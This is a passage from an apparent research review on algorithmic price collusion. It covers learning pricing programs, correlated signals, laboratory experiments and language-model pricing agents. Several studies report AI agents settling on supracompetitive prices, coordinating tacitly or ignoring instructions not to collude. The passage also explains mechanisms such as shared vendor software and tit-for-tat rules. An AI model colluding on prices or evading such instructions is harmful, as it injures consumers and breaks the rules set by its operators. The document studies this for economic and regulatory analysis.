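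A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its model also earns more than one that ignores them. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals does not reliably lead to collusion, because each seller would do better if it stopped ignoring them.

However, their model assumes that the sellers' random price changes are independent, and a shared signal could make them correlated. For example, two sellers might let one software supplier schedule their price tests. If the supplier always tested high prices for both on the same days, ρ would stay close to 1, and the formula would put both firms near 6 even if they never stopped experimenting. This is an inference from the formula, not one of Wu and Zeevi's results. They cite related work by Light and Wang (2026), in which correlated experiments lead to an equilibrium based on sellers' beliefs about how rivals will respond.

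### Identical programs in lockstep

Two copies of one program can run the same experiments at the same time without any outside signal. Douglas and colleagues study sellers that choose repeatedly between a high and a low price and see only their own profits. The linear market fits their model if both firms can charge only 4 or 6. As before, each earns 36 if both charge 6 and 32 if both charge 4. If only one charges 4, it earns 40 and the other earns 24.

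Suppose both firms use the same upper-confidence-bound program. It gives each price a score equal to its average profit so far plus 10/√n, where n is the number of times the program has tried that price. It then charges the price with the higher score. Both copies start by trying 4 and then 6.

| Round | Both charge | Each earns | Score of 4 afterwards | Score of 6 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
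| 1 | 4 | 32 | 42.00 | Not yet tried |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 42.00 | 46.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 42.00 | 43.07 |
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 42.00 | 41.77 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 39.07 | 41.77 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 39.07 | 41.00 |

After round 4, the score of 6 has fallen below that of 4, so both firms try 4 again in the same round, earn 32 again and return to 6. However long they continue, they will charge 4 only seven times. Neither finds out that it would earn 40 if it alone charged 4, because the other always makes the same change in the same round.

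A random start doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose firm 1 tries 4 first while firm 2 tries 6, and they swap in round 2. Each has earned 40 at the low price and 24 at the high one. Their records are identical, so from round 3 they choose the same prices. At first both charge 4, but each earns only 32 a round, so the score of 4 gradually falls. In round 35, after what looks like 34 rounds of competition, both try 6 again, earn 36 each and keep charging 6.

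Douglas and colleagues prove that identical deterministic programs always come to favor the high price in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as long as they try each price at least once. They call this "naive collusion". No threat of punishment sustains it, so many economists would not count it as collusion. It would not happen with the domination-avoiding learners in the previous section, because they compare what every price would have earned, and 4 would have earned more than 6 in every round.

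### How much randomness prevents lockstep

If a firm's rival charges the same price in a share m of the firm's trials of each price, the high price earns 24 + 12m on average and the low price earns 40 − 8m, so the high price looks better only if m is above 0.8. Two firms that chose prices by separate coin tosses would match only about half the time, and would find that a price of 4 earns 36 on average and a price of 6 earns 30.

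Two firms that test prices at random could match by luck if the test is short. If each firm tosses a coin four times to choose between two prices, the chance that all four choices match is 1 in 16. Douglas and colleagues show that when programs test prices at random for a fixed period and then commit to the better one, the probability of collusion falls exponentially with the length of the test.

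Programs that never stop experimenting do not collude in the long run if their behaviour settles into a fixed pattern. Suppose each firm usually charges 6 but picks at random between 4 and 6 in 10% of rounds. Each firm's rival therefore charges 4 in 5% of rounds, whatever the firm itself does. Charging 6 earns a firm 35.4 on average and charging 4 earns it 39.6, so both firms learn to undercut.

The result is less predictable if the programs gradually stop experimenting. Early on, both try prices at random and learn that 4 is more profitable. As both move to 4, the average profit from 4 falls towards 32. The average profit from 6 depends partly on the early rounds, when the rival was also trying 6 about half the time. If the average for 4 eventually falls below the average for 6, the programs switch to 6.

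Douglas and colleagues derive an approximate rule for programs that slowly reduce how often they experiment. The rule compares how much more a firm earns when both firms charge the low price, and when both charge the high price, than when its rival undercuts it. Collusion is likely if the first gain is less than a quarter of the second. In the linear market, the gains are 8 and 12, so the rule predicts competition. If each firm earned only 26 when both charged the low price, the gains would be 2 and 12, and the rule would predict collusion.

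Real competitors rarely run identical programs that start at the same time. Douglas and colleagues therefore simulated programs with different exploration settings, and 41.3% of about 73,000 games with randomly chosen profits ended in collusion. When one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, the figure was 37.7% of about 71,000 games. Outcomes varied erratically with small changes in the settings, so these percentages describe the mix of games simulated and don't estimate the risk of collusion in real markets.

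Another simulation used a market with logit demand, 100 possible prices up to 10 and a competitive price of 3. Identical upper-confidence-bound programs learned to charge the maximum price when profits had no random noise. With noise, they generally charged less than programs that tested prices and then committed to one, which suggests that noise easily disrupts perfectly matched pricing.

In these simulations, the shared program acts as a correlation device because it determines when both sellers experiment. A common signal could do the same for sellers with different software. If two programs both tried a high price whenever a published index rose and a low price whenever it fell, they could pass the 80% threshold without sharing any code. Douglas and colleagues did not test such an index, but they warn that a company supplying one learning algorithm to several competitors could cause supracompetitive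 prices without designing it to do so.

### Programs that fall into step

The behaviour of randomising programs can also become linked while they learn. According to Douglas and colleagues, Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) call this "spontaneous coupling". Banchio and Mantegazza study reinforcement-learning programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. As in the lockstep simulations, the programs do not base their choices on their rival's prices.

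Such a link can form in the two-price market. Suppose each program estimates the profit from each price and, after charging a price, moves that price's estimate 10% of the way towards the profit it just earned. Both programs estimate that the high price, 6, earns 36 and the low price, 4, earns 35, so both charge 6. Program 1 then experiments with 4.

| Round | Program 1 charges | Program 2 charges | Program 1's estimates afterwards (price 6, price 4) | Program 2's estimates afterwards (price 6, price 4) |
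|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 36.0, 35.5 | 34.8, 35.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 34.8, 35.5 | 34.8, 35.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 34.8, 35.2 | 34.8, 35.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 34.8, 34.8 | 34.8, 34.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 34.8, 34.6 | 34.8, 34.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 34.9, 34.6 | 34.9, 34.6 |

After round 4, the estimate for the low price is still very slightly higher. Program 1's price cut lowers program 2's profit, so program 2 cuts its own price, which lowers program 1's profit. Both charge 4 for three rounds. The low price brings both programs less profit than expected, so they return to 6 in the same round.

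These programs have no record of their rival's prices and give no weight to future profit, so this pattern can't be a threat. But it looks like a punishment followed by forgiveness, much like the price war that Calvano and colleagues set off with a forced cut. An investigator who relied on price records alone could easily confuse the two.

The example also helps explain why more experimentation seems to prevent collusion in some studies but not in others. The programs that Douglas and colleagues analyse weight all past profits equally, so the order of events doesn't matter and a single experiment eventually has almost no effect. A program that gives more weight to recent profits can keep reacting to its rival's latest move.

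### A market price that every trader watches

Traders in a financial market all see the same price. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates several speculators who know an asset's true value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. The other participants are a market maker who sets the price, investors who respond only to the price, and noise traders who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

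When speculators trade aggressively on what they know, the price moves towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for all of them. They therefore collude by trading cautiously. Each speculator is a program that bases its decisions on a small amount of information, including the previous round's price.

The programs learned to use the price to police each other when there was little noise trading and the price was only loosely tied to the asset's value. They traded cautiously while the price stayed near its expected level and aggressively after it moved too far away, much like the firms in Green and Porter's model. With heavy noise trading, a large price movement would be weak evidence that anyone had traded too much.

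Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational speculators can't collude this way when noise trading is heavy or the price closely reflects the asset's value. The programs didn't learn to do it under those conditions either, but they still earned more than they would have under competition because of an error in learning.

Suppose an aggressive strategy earns either 40 or −20 with equal probability, for an average of 10, while a cautious one always earns 8. A program starts with correct estimates of both averages, and after each result it moves its estimate for the strategy it used 10% of the way towards that result. A single loss of 20 lowers its estimate for the aggressive strategy from 10 to 7. The program then switches to the cautious strategy, and its estimate for the aggressive one stays at 7 unless it tries that strategy again. A gain of 40 would have had a less lasting effect, because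 the program would have kept trading aggressively and a later run of losses could still have made it switch.

A speculator who made this mistake alone would lose money, but when all the speculators make it, they reveal less of what they know and all earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the price-based scheme collusion through "artificial intelligence".

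Less noise trading strengthens price-based collusion, because the price becomes a better signal, but it weakens collusion through error, because the programs learn more accurately. When the programs give more weight to future profits, price-based collusion gets stronger and collusion through error changes little. A regulator that could run a firm's trading programs in a simulated market might use these differences to tell which kind of collusion was occurring.

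Dou and colleagues vary the amount of noise, which changes how informative the price is, but keep the learning method the same. This comes closer to testing the signal itself than most pricing simulations do. But noise also affects how well the programs learn, and the price is only partly a common signal, as in Green and Porter's model.

All the speculators in these simulations use the same algorithm with identical settings, which Dou and colleagues consider helpful but not essential for collusion. They argue that a speculator would be unlikely to adopt a better algorithm, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. Wu and Zeevi's sellers face a similar choice, but each does better by switching to the more accurate model, whatever the others do. For Dou and colleagues' argument to hold, the firms using the algorithms would have to expect retaliation and care enough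 about the future to avoid it. The choice of algorithm would then be a form of tacit collusion between the firms themselves.

### Programs that receive messages from a correlation device

A more direct test is to give learning programs an outside signal and see whether they use it. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2014) does this for agents that must divide a limited number of channels among themselves. The agents see a common signal with K possible values and learn separately what to do after each value. For every value, they settle on one of the efficient Nash equilibria at random.

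With more signal values, the division becomes fairer. If two agents want the same channel and the signal has only one value, the winner keeps the channel for good. With two values, there is a 50% chance that the same agent wins the channel for both. With ten, the chance that one agent wins it for every value is only about 0.2%. So a signal with no meaning of its own can produce a rota like the one that helped two sellers divide a city in the section on game theory. But the paper assumes that the agents are willing to cooperate.

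In *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015), all agents see the same random number between 0 and 1 in each round. Each agent's strategy divides this range into equal parts and assigns an action to each. One seller might go north whenever the number is below 0.5 and south otherwise, while the other does the reverse. The paper gives a learning rule under which the agents' joint behaviour is an efficient coarse correlated equilibrium most of the time. The rule could help sellers divide a city, but it would not raise prices in the linear market, where the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both firms to charge 4.

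Private recommendations were harder for neural networks to learn from. In a University of Warwick student paper, *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, Sampat (2026) trained two networks on a stream of different coordination games. Each network received the game's payoffs and a private recommendation from a mediator. Sampat first trained each network to minimise a one-game version of external regret.

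Both networks learned to ignore the mediator and chose the same action whatever it recommended, so the success rate was 0%. Making the recommendation a larger part of the input didn't help, and neither did forcing the network to combine it with the payoffs. When Sampat began the training with games in which obeying gave both players a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium, the final success rate rose to 43%.

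The training objective did little to reward the networks for following the mediator's recommendations. In a coordination game, two players have no regret whether they always choose the same equilibrium or follow a mediator from one equilibrium to another. Once one network ignores the recommendations, the other gains nothing by following them.

Sampat then replaced the objective with one based on the obedience condition. It penalised any gain a network could have made by departing from its recommendation, given how the other network would respond to its own recommendation. With this objective, the networks learned to follow the mediator, including in games they hadn't seen during training.

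This doesn't show that self-interested sellers would learn to obey. In Sampat's formula, a network's penalty depends on the other network's behaviour and not on its own choice. The penalty therefore falls when the other network makes obeying worthwhile, which is closer to training a team than to training competitors. Both players in these games also wanted to coordinate. In a single round of the linear market, a recommendation to charge 6 could not satisfy the obedience condition, however much the networks were trained.

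None of the three papers concerns repeated pricing, where sunspots have their main theoretical uses. A researcher could test for those uses by adding a meaningless public signal to what Q-learning sellers observe, letting them learn, and then scrambling the signal for one of them. If prices fell, the sellers must have been relying on the signal.

### Learning times, varied rivals and changing demand

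One objection to these simulations is that simulated sellers can practise for far longer than real ones. At a typical setting, the programs that Calvano and colleagues studied took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which is about 590 days at one price change a minute, or 97 years at one an hour. Profits start to rise well before then, but a shop that changes its prices once a day would still wait a very long time. The objection is weaker for identical deterministic programs, which moved together from the first rounds in the two-price example.

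A firm could train its program in a simulated market before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested how much of that training would carry over by giving new partners to programs that had learned to collude. The profit-gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 because each original pair had developed its own way of coordinating. The new pairs then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A familiar public signal might help new partners coordinate sooner, but this experiment did not include one.

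Adding sellers made collusion harder but did not end it. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When one seller kept entering and leaving the market, the index fell below 0.60, and many price cuts went unpunished or cost the price-cutting program very little. All these sellers used Q-learning, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that coordination may be easier between programs of the same kind. A market that mixes learning programs, fixed rules and human managers could behave quite differently.

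In real markets, demand and costs also change in more complicated ways than in these simulations. Calvano and colleagues tried market-wide demand shocks that lasted one round, but not persistent shocks to one firm's demand or costs. They point out that rivals would struggle to interpret the price cuts that followed a persistent shock. A seller might cut its price because its supplier lowered its prices, and a rival could mistake this for undercutting and start a price war. A published cost index might prevent this mistake, but it could also help sellers recognise real undercutting and punish it.

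## Laboratory experiments with people who receive common signals

In a laboratory, researchers can give people a signal, reword it or remove it, and see whether behavior changes. Few simulations of pricing programs do this. Most of the laboratory experiments use games in which players mainly need to coordinate, so they are better evidence of when people follow a signal than of whether a signal can keep prices high.

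### Signals with and without an obvious meaning

*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) reported the first direct evidence that a sunspot, here a random announcement, can affect market prices. The market had a high and a low equilibrium price, and participants received announcements such as "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". Prices always responded in call markets, where traders cannot see one another's bids and offers. In double auctions, where they can, prices responded in only four of nine cases, according to *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2012). Traders could probably predict what others would do better from real bids than from a random announcement.

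When the announcements mentioned sunshine and rain instead, they had no effect. But participants in those sessions also had no training phase linking each announcement to a price, so the wording alone may not explain the result.

In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) had 214 students in Hong Kong play 60 rounds of a game in which two players earn nothing unless they choose the same action. If both choose X, one gets 9 and the other 3, and if both choose Y, the payoffs are reversed. Before each round, a computer showed both players the same random announcement, except in a control group that saw none. The announcement was X or Y in some sessions and @ or # in others, and nothing else differed between these sessions. The instructions never described the announcements as recommendations. If both players followed them, each would earn 6 on average, compared with 2.25 in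 the equilibrium where they randomise independently.

| Announcement | Coordination with changing partners | Last ten rounds only | Coordination with a fixed partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 91.1% | 99.3% | 85.7% |
| @ or # | 58.0% | 67.4% | 91.5% |
| None | 54.8% | 59.6% | 86.9% |

People who changed partners within a group of six first had to develop a shared reading of @ and #, although in theory these symbols should work as well as X and Y. Four of the nine groups never developed one. Three came to read @ as X and two came to read it as Y, so someone who moved between groups could have misread the symbol. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues paired with new partners had a similar problem.

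Announcements made no significant difference when participants kept the same partner. Most pairs who received no announcements took turns, and two of the eight pairs who saw @ or # ignored the symbols and did the same. Like these pairs, established rivals have a shared history, so an outside signal may help them less than it helps sellers who have just entered a market.

### Signals that nearly match

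Fehr and colleagues had two players each choose a number from 0 to 100. The further apart the numbers were, the more both players lost. Any number worked equally well if both chose it, but 50 was the safest guess. The researchers then showed players a random signal of 0 or 100. When both saw the same public signal, they learned to choose the number it showed almost every time, without being trained or advised to.

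Private signals that usually match should not coordinate players' choices in this game. Suppose two players' signals match 90% of the time, and one player always chooses the number they see. The loss grows with the square of the gap between the two choices, so the other player does best by choosing the first player's expected choice, which is 90 after a signal of 100 and 10 after a signal of 0. The first player's best reply is then 82 after a signal of 100. Each further round of this reasoning brings the choices closer to 50, and in equilibrium the players ignore their signals.

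Fehr and colleagues found that highly correlated private signals influenced some people's choices. Adding private signals to a public one made the public signal less effective because some people followed their private signals instead. Two hotels that buy demand forecasts from different suppliers also receive highly correlated private signals. If their managers treat the forecasts as common knowledge, the hotels' prices could move together in ways that equilibrium theory would not predict.

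### Which recommendations people obey

People may ignore even a clear public signal if they can see a better arrangement. Fehr and colleagues describe an experiment by Beugnot and others in which groups of three saw a random announcement of "work" or "strike". Both were equilibria, but working paid more, and the groups moved towards working regardless of the announcement.

Private recommendations are harder to follow because each player has to guess what the other was told. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, tested them in a version of the hold-back-or-flood game. Each player gets 39 if both hold back and 3 if both flood. If only one floods, that player gets 48 and the other gets 9. The recommendation was for both to hold back 25% of the time and for only one, chosen with equal probability, to flood the rest of the time. Players followed their recommendations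 about 80% of the time.

People followed recommendations more often when they played against robots that always did so. This was still true when another person received the robot's earnings, so Cason and Sharma concluded that people had disobeyed because they doubted that others would obey, not because they cared about the other player's payoff.

With these payoffs, even slight doubts of this kind could make disobeying the better choice. A player who hears "hold back" expects 21 from either action if the rival is certain to obey. If the rival disobeys each recommendation 20% of the time, holding back is worth 22.2 and flooding 22.8. Flooding is also better at any smaller chance of disobedience. A designer who expects mistakes should therefore make obeying clearly better than disobeying, even if this lowers the theoretical payoff.

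Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, compared four sets of recommendations in a similar game with 192 participants. Each player gets 7 if both hold back and nothing if both flood. If only one floods, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. Everyone played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without.

| Recommendations | Average payoff if both obey | Does obeying pay if the rival obeys? | How often people obeyed | Obedience expected by chance | Actual average payoff |
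|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: both hold back a third of the time, otherwise one floods | 6.33 | Yes | 73.3% | 53.1% | 5.44 |
| Nash: exactly one floods | 6.00 | Yes | 67.2% | 50.0% | 5.65 |
| Bad: both flood 20% of the time, otherwise one floods | 4.80 | Yes | 54.1% | 48.3% | 5.18 |
| Very good: both hold back 80% of the time, otherwise one floods | 6.80 | No | 59.9% | 58.0% | 5.35 |

The chance figures show how often people's actions would match the recommendations if they ignored them and played the mixed equilibrium instead.

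The "very good" recommendations most resemble an attempt to fix prices in a market where firms meet only once. Both players would gain if both obeyed, but a player told to "hold back" can expect 6.56 from obeying and 8 from flooding. People obeyed these recommendations hardly more often than by chance, which suggests that those who followed the "good" recommendations were not just trying to please the experimenters.

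People mostly ignored the bad recommendations too, even though these satisfy the obedience condition. By randomising independently, they could expect a payoff of 5.4, compared with 4.8 from following the recommendations. An analyst who checks only whether a signal satisfies the obedience condition could therefore overestimate its influence.

Players followed the good recommendations 73% of the time but earned little more as a result. Both members of a pair followed them only 53% of the time, and the average payoff was 5.44, compared with 5.39 in rounds without recommendations. Average payoffs did not differ significantly between the four sets.

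### People who design the recommendations

In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) had participants act as the mediator. Participants chose how often to recommend each combination of actions to two robots, which would follow a recommendation only if doing so was in their interest. A participant earned nothing unless the robots would follow every recommendation. If they would, the participant's earnings rose with the payoff of the worse-off robot. Participants had five attempts at each of five games.

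In the game that Duffy, Lai and Lim used, 79% of participants found the best scheme, a shared coin toss between the two equilibria. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the actions match and the other wins if they differ, 73% did. In two versions of the hold-back-or-flood game, only 18% and 30% found the best scheme, although more than 90% found one that the robots would follow. Participants tended to make the recommendation that both players hold back less often than they could have.

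In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% of participants succeeded, even though they just had to tell both robots to defect every time. Many kept recommending cooperation, which no self-interested robot would accept. An inexperienced organiser of a price-fixing scheme could make the same mistake by recommending a price that every member would undercut.

### Public signals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

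In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested an information structure adapted from Awaya and Krishna's theory of noisy monitoring. They recruited 144 students and analysed data from 136. Each player's expected payoff was 26 if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector's expected payoff was 34 and the other player's was 8. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

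Players saw two public signals, one about each player, but never saw each other's actions. Each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In the control version, errors in the two signals were independent. In the correlated version, the signals always matched if both players had chosen the same action, although both could be wrong, so signals that differed meant one player had defected.

A pair could therefore cooperate until the signals first differed and then defect for the rest of the match. Two cooperators would never trigger this punishment by accident, and a lone defection would trigger it 68% of the time. Bao and colleagues calculated that this plan is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 54%, whereas sustaining cooperation with independent signals would require a chance of about 81%. The experiment used an 80% chance, which was high enough for full cooperation in the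 correlated version but just too low for cooperation in the control.

More than half of the participants noticed the correlation and used it, mostly by following the plan above, but they did not cooperate more than the control group. Their punishments were permanent, so one detected defection ended cooperation for the rest of the match. Participants in the control group were more forgiving than theory predicted, perhaps because a bad signal never proved that anyone had defected. This result suggests that better monitoring does not always increase collusion, at least among people.

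The participants could chat for two minutes before each match, so any cooperation was not purely tacit. Because the signals depended on the participants' actions, they resembled the market price in Green and Porter's model more than an outside index.

### Pricing rules suggested by a platform

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a common signal in a market with pricing software. The analysis covers 966 participants, recruited online and grouped into 483 pairs. Each participant acted as a seller and wrote a pricing rule on a dashboard like those of commercial repricing tools. The rule set a starting price and specified how to change it after winning or losing a sale.

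The two rules then competed for 50 periods. Sellers had no costs and could charge from 2 to 10. The seller with the lower price made one sale each period, with ties broken at random. Each pair played five games and could revise their rules between games. The competitive price was 2, but two sellers could also sustain a price of 10 in equilibrium if each kept its price after winning and matched its rival's after losing.

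The researchers gave different pairs different versions of the dashboard. Some versions included a warning about price wars and encouragement to think about long-run profit. One of these also had a button that filled in a "tit-for-tat" rule with a starting price of 10, and text explaining that both sellers could earn more if both used the rule.

| Dashboard | Average market price | Increase over basic version | Profit-gain index |
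|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.43 | – | 0.18 |
| Chatbot with neutral advice | 3.52 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| Price-war warning | 4.13 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Warning and a chatbot that encouraged cooperation | 4.15 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Warning and the tit-for-tat button | 5.28 | 1.85 | 0.41 |

The button raised prices by more than half, although many sellers didn't follow its suggestion. In that version, 40% of the rules were of the tit-for-tat type, compared with 8% in the basic version. The menu also offered tit-for-tat, but it gave rivals several rules to agree on instead of one, and sellers used its undercutting and price-cycling rules about as often as tit-for-tat, or more often.

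Much of the button's effect came through starting prices. When Hillenbrand and colleagues adjusted for the lower of the two starting prices in each pair, the estimated increase fell from 1.85 to 0.23 and was no longer significant. This fits the idea that rivals need help to reach a high price together.

But a dashboard could also raise prices by persuading each seller separately. To test this, the researchers took the rules that people wrote for the first game and simulated matches against sellers who had used the basic dashboard. Rules from the version with the button still raised prices by 0.63, and rules from the version with only a warning raised them by 0.33. Rules from the neutral chatbot version again made no significant difference.

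The increase was much larger when both sellers had seen the button, which suggests that shared exposure accounts for a substantial part of the button's effect. The comparison is inexact because the simulated matches used only first-game rules, while 1.85 is an average over all five games. A cleaner test would show the button to one seller in some pairs and to both in others, and vary whether sellers knew what their rival had seen.

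Some features of the setting also made high prices easier to sustain. Each seller faced the same single rival throughout, buyers always bought, and neither seller could change a rule during a game to exploit the other's high price.

### Why software may respond differently

People in these experiments tended to follow a signal when they understood it, could gain by following it and trusted others to follow it too. Software can differ from people on each of these points.

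Clear wording may help a language model, or a manager who sets the rules for a simple program, but "X" and "@" are equally arbitrary to a program that learns only from profits. Hillenbrand and colleagues' results apply most directly to the manager.

A program's incentive to follow recommendations depends on how its profit is defined. People stopped following the "very good" recommendations within 20 rounds, and a program that maximises current profit should eventually do the same. But a company may set its software to apply a vendor's recommended price automatically. The software would then follow the recommendation even when another price would be more profitable, until someone at the company noticed and changed the setting.

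Trust may be easier to establish between programs than between people. A seller who knows that a rival's software always applies the recommended price is in the same position as the participants in Cason and Sharma's experiment who played against robots that always followed recommendations. This certainty removes the main reason to disobey in a game where obeying is the best reply to an obedient rival, but it only makes undercutting safer in a single round of price competition.

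## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model can set prices without the long practice that Q-learning programs need, because it has already been trained on a large body of text. It can also read instructions, forecasts and news, so it could respond to shared signals that a program trained only on its own profits could not interpret. Most experiments so far leave out such signals. They put agents in single-round games or in simulated markets where the agents see past prices.

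### Copies of one model with no signal and no history

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well copies of one model coordinate when they can rely only on knowing that they are copies. Each game lasted one round. Each agent saw the payoffs, an instruction to maximise its own reward and a statement that its counterparts ran the same model. The study covered about 53,000 games and 13 models, of which two were commercial (Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) and 11 were smaller models with published weights.

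The score for each game resembles the profit-gain index. It is 0 if the joint payoff equals that of the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 if the joint payoff is the highest in the payoff table, and −1 if it is the lowest. Suppose two players get 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, their expected joint payoff is 2.4, which scores 0. If both choose A, they get 5 in total and score 1. If each chooses the action that could earn it 3, their choices differ, so they get nothing and score −1.

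In two-player games, Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and games like the one just described. Games with ten actions were not noticeably harder than games with two.

A positive score in the prisoner's dilemma means that the agents cooperated at least some of the time, although each would have earned more by defecting, whatever the other did. Most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. No correlation device could give a self-interested player a reason to cooperate in that game, so the theory of signals does not explain this cooperation. The most likely explanation, described by Hammond and colleagues, is that an agent expects a copy of itself to make the same choice.

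The smaller models did much worse when the agents had to act differently from each other. Three of them scored below −0.5 in games that reward different choices, which is close to the worst possible result. Another, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88 in the game where the players want to match but prefer different actions. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that copies with the same information tend to reach the same choice by the same reasoning, and nothing leads them to choose differently.

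That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 scored at least 0.86 in the games that reward different choices. As the section on game theory showed, two copies with nothing to tell them apart can choose different districts of a city at most half the time, which would score 0 here. But the experiment labeled the two agents Player 1 and Player 2, and the stronger models may have used those labels to take different roles.

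Teams of two or three agents found coordination even harder. With two actions to choose from, eight of the smaller models scored below 0 in three of the six types of team game. With three actions, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so these results don't show how the strongest models would have done.

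### Where an outside signal would help most

Sinishaw and colleagues gave the agents no signal, but their results suggest that one would be most useful where agents don't already choose the same action. In the game with payoffs of 3 and 2, a public coin toss between A and B would give each player 2.5 on average, compared with 1.2 if they randomise independently and nothing if each chooses its favourite.

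A signal could help teams even more. In one of the team games, a single agent's work can benefit everyone, but an agent that works earns less than one that doesn't. If one worker is enough and four copies of a model each work independently with probability w, exactly one works with probability 4w(1 − w)³, which is at most about 42%. A public random number that picks one of the four by name would raise this to 100%, if each copy knows its own name. Bid rotation has the same structure, because colluding bidders need one of them to win and the others to lose.

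### The wording of the instructions

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the best-known pricing experiment with language models. Two agents based on GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds in the standard test market that Calvano and colleagues used. Before each round, each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written after the previous round. Neither agent was told how demand worked or that its rival was a computer program.

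The researchers instructed all the agents to maximise long-run profit and none to collude. In one version of the instructions, they then repeated that profit was important. In the other, they encouraged agents to gather data by setting risky or aggressive prices, and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran 21 markets with each version.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the version that repeated the importance of profit. In those markets, joint profit was close to the monopoly maximum, even though some prices were above the monopoly price. The remark about lower prices changed what the agents paid attention to rather than telling them something they didn't know. When the researchers asked agents that had not seen it whether a lower price would typically sell more, they consistently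 answered yes.

Agents with the profit-focused instructions also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether this text affected prices. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. They ran 3,024 of these tests, using three sentences for both agents in all 42 markets at 12 rounds. The new prices were substantially higher than the original ones.

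Each test changed the text that only one seller read, so shared wording can raise prices without helping sellers coordinate, if it makes each seller more cautious separately. Hillenbrand and colleagues' tit-for-tat button had a similar effect on people individually. An investigator who found that two competitors used the same prompt from the same vendor would have to consider whether the prompt helped them coordinate or only made each of them more cautious.

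Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with the newer GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, and the main results held. They also held when the researchers added noise, made demand unequal or paired different pricing programs.

Evidence is mixed on whether explicitly telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. However, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and others in which pairs of agents chose how much to produce, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but enforcing the rule from outside did. The agents had different costs and could collude by each leaving one product to the other, which an agent might not recognise as forbidden by its instructions.

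### What the agents can see

The format in which agents receive market information can matter as much as their instructions. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a language model to set prices when sellers offer an identical good and the cheaper one makes every sale. In one, the agent read all recent prices, including its rival's, and named a price every round. In the other, the agent read a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and gave the probability of charging each price on a list.

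Two agents of the first kind kept prices above the competitive level. With two of the second kind, prices fell quickly and stayed near the lowest on the list. To find out why, Bichler and colleagues started from the first design, in a market with differentiated products, and changed one feature at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full list with a summary, lowered prices more than any other single change. (Each version had only five runs, and some gave widely varying results, so the size of these effects is uncertain.)

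The agents' notes changed too. When agents saw full histories with their rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival in some way, for example by mentioning price wars. When they saw summaries without those prices, the figure was 3% to 6%. An agent that can't see its rival's prices can't easily follow a price rise or punish a cut.

Keppo and colleagues also varied access to rivals' past prices. Prices ended up 22% above the competitive level when both agents had full access, and 7% above it when one agent had less data than the other.

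Both sellers can see the price history, much as firms in Green and Porter's model can see the market price. But the history comes from the sellers' own actions, so these experiments show how well agents collude when they can watch each other. They provide little evidence about how the same agents would use an outside index or forecast.

### Sellers that differ

Real competitors may want different things from their software or buy it from different suppliers. Keppo and colleagues tested these differences one at a time, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. They made an agent patient or impatient by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

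| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
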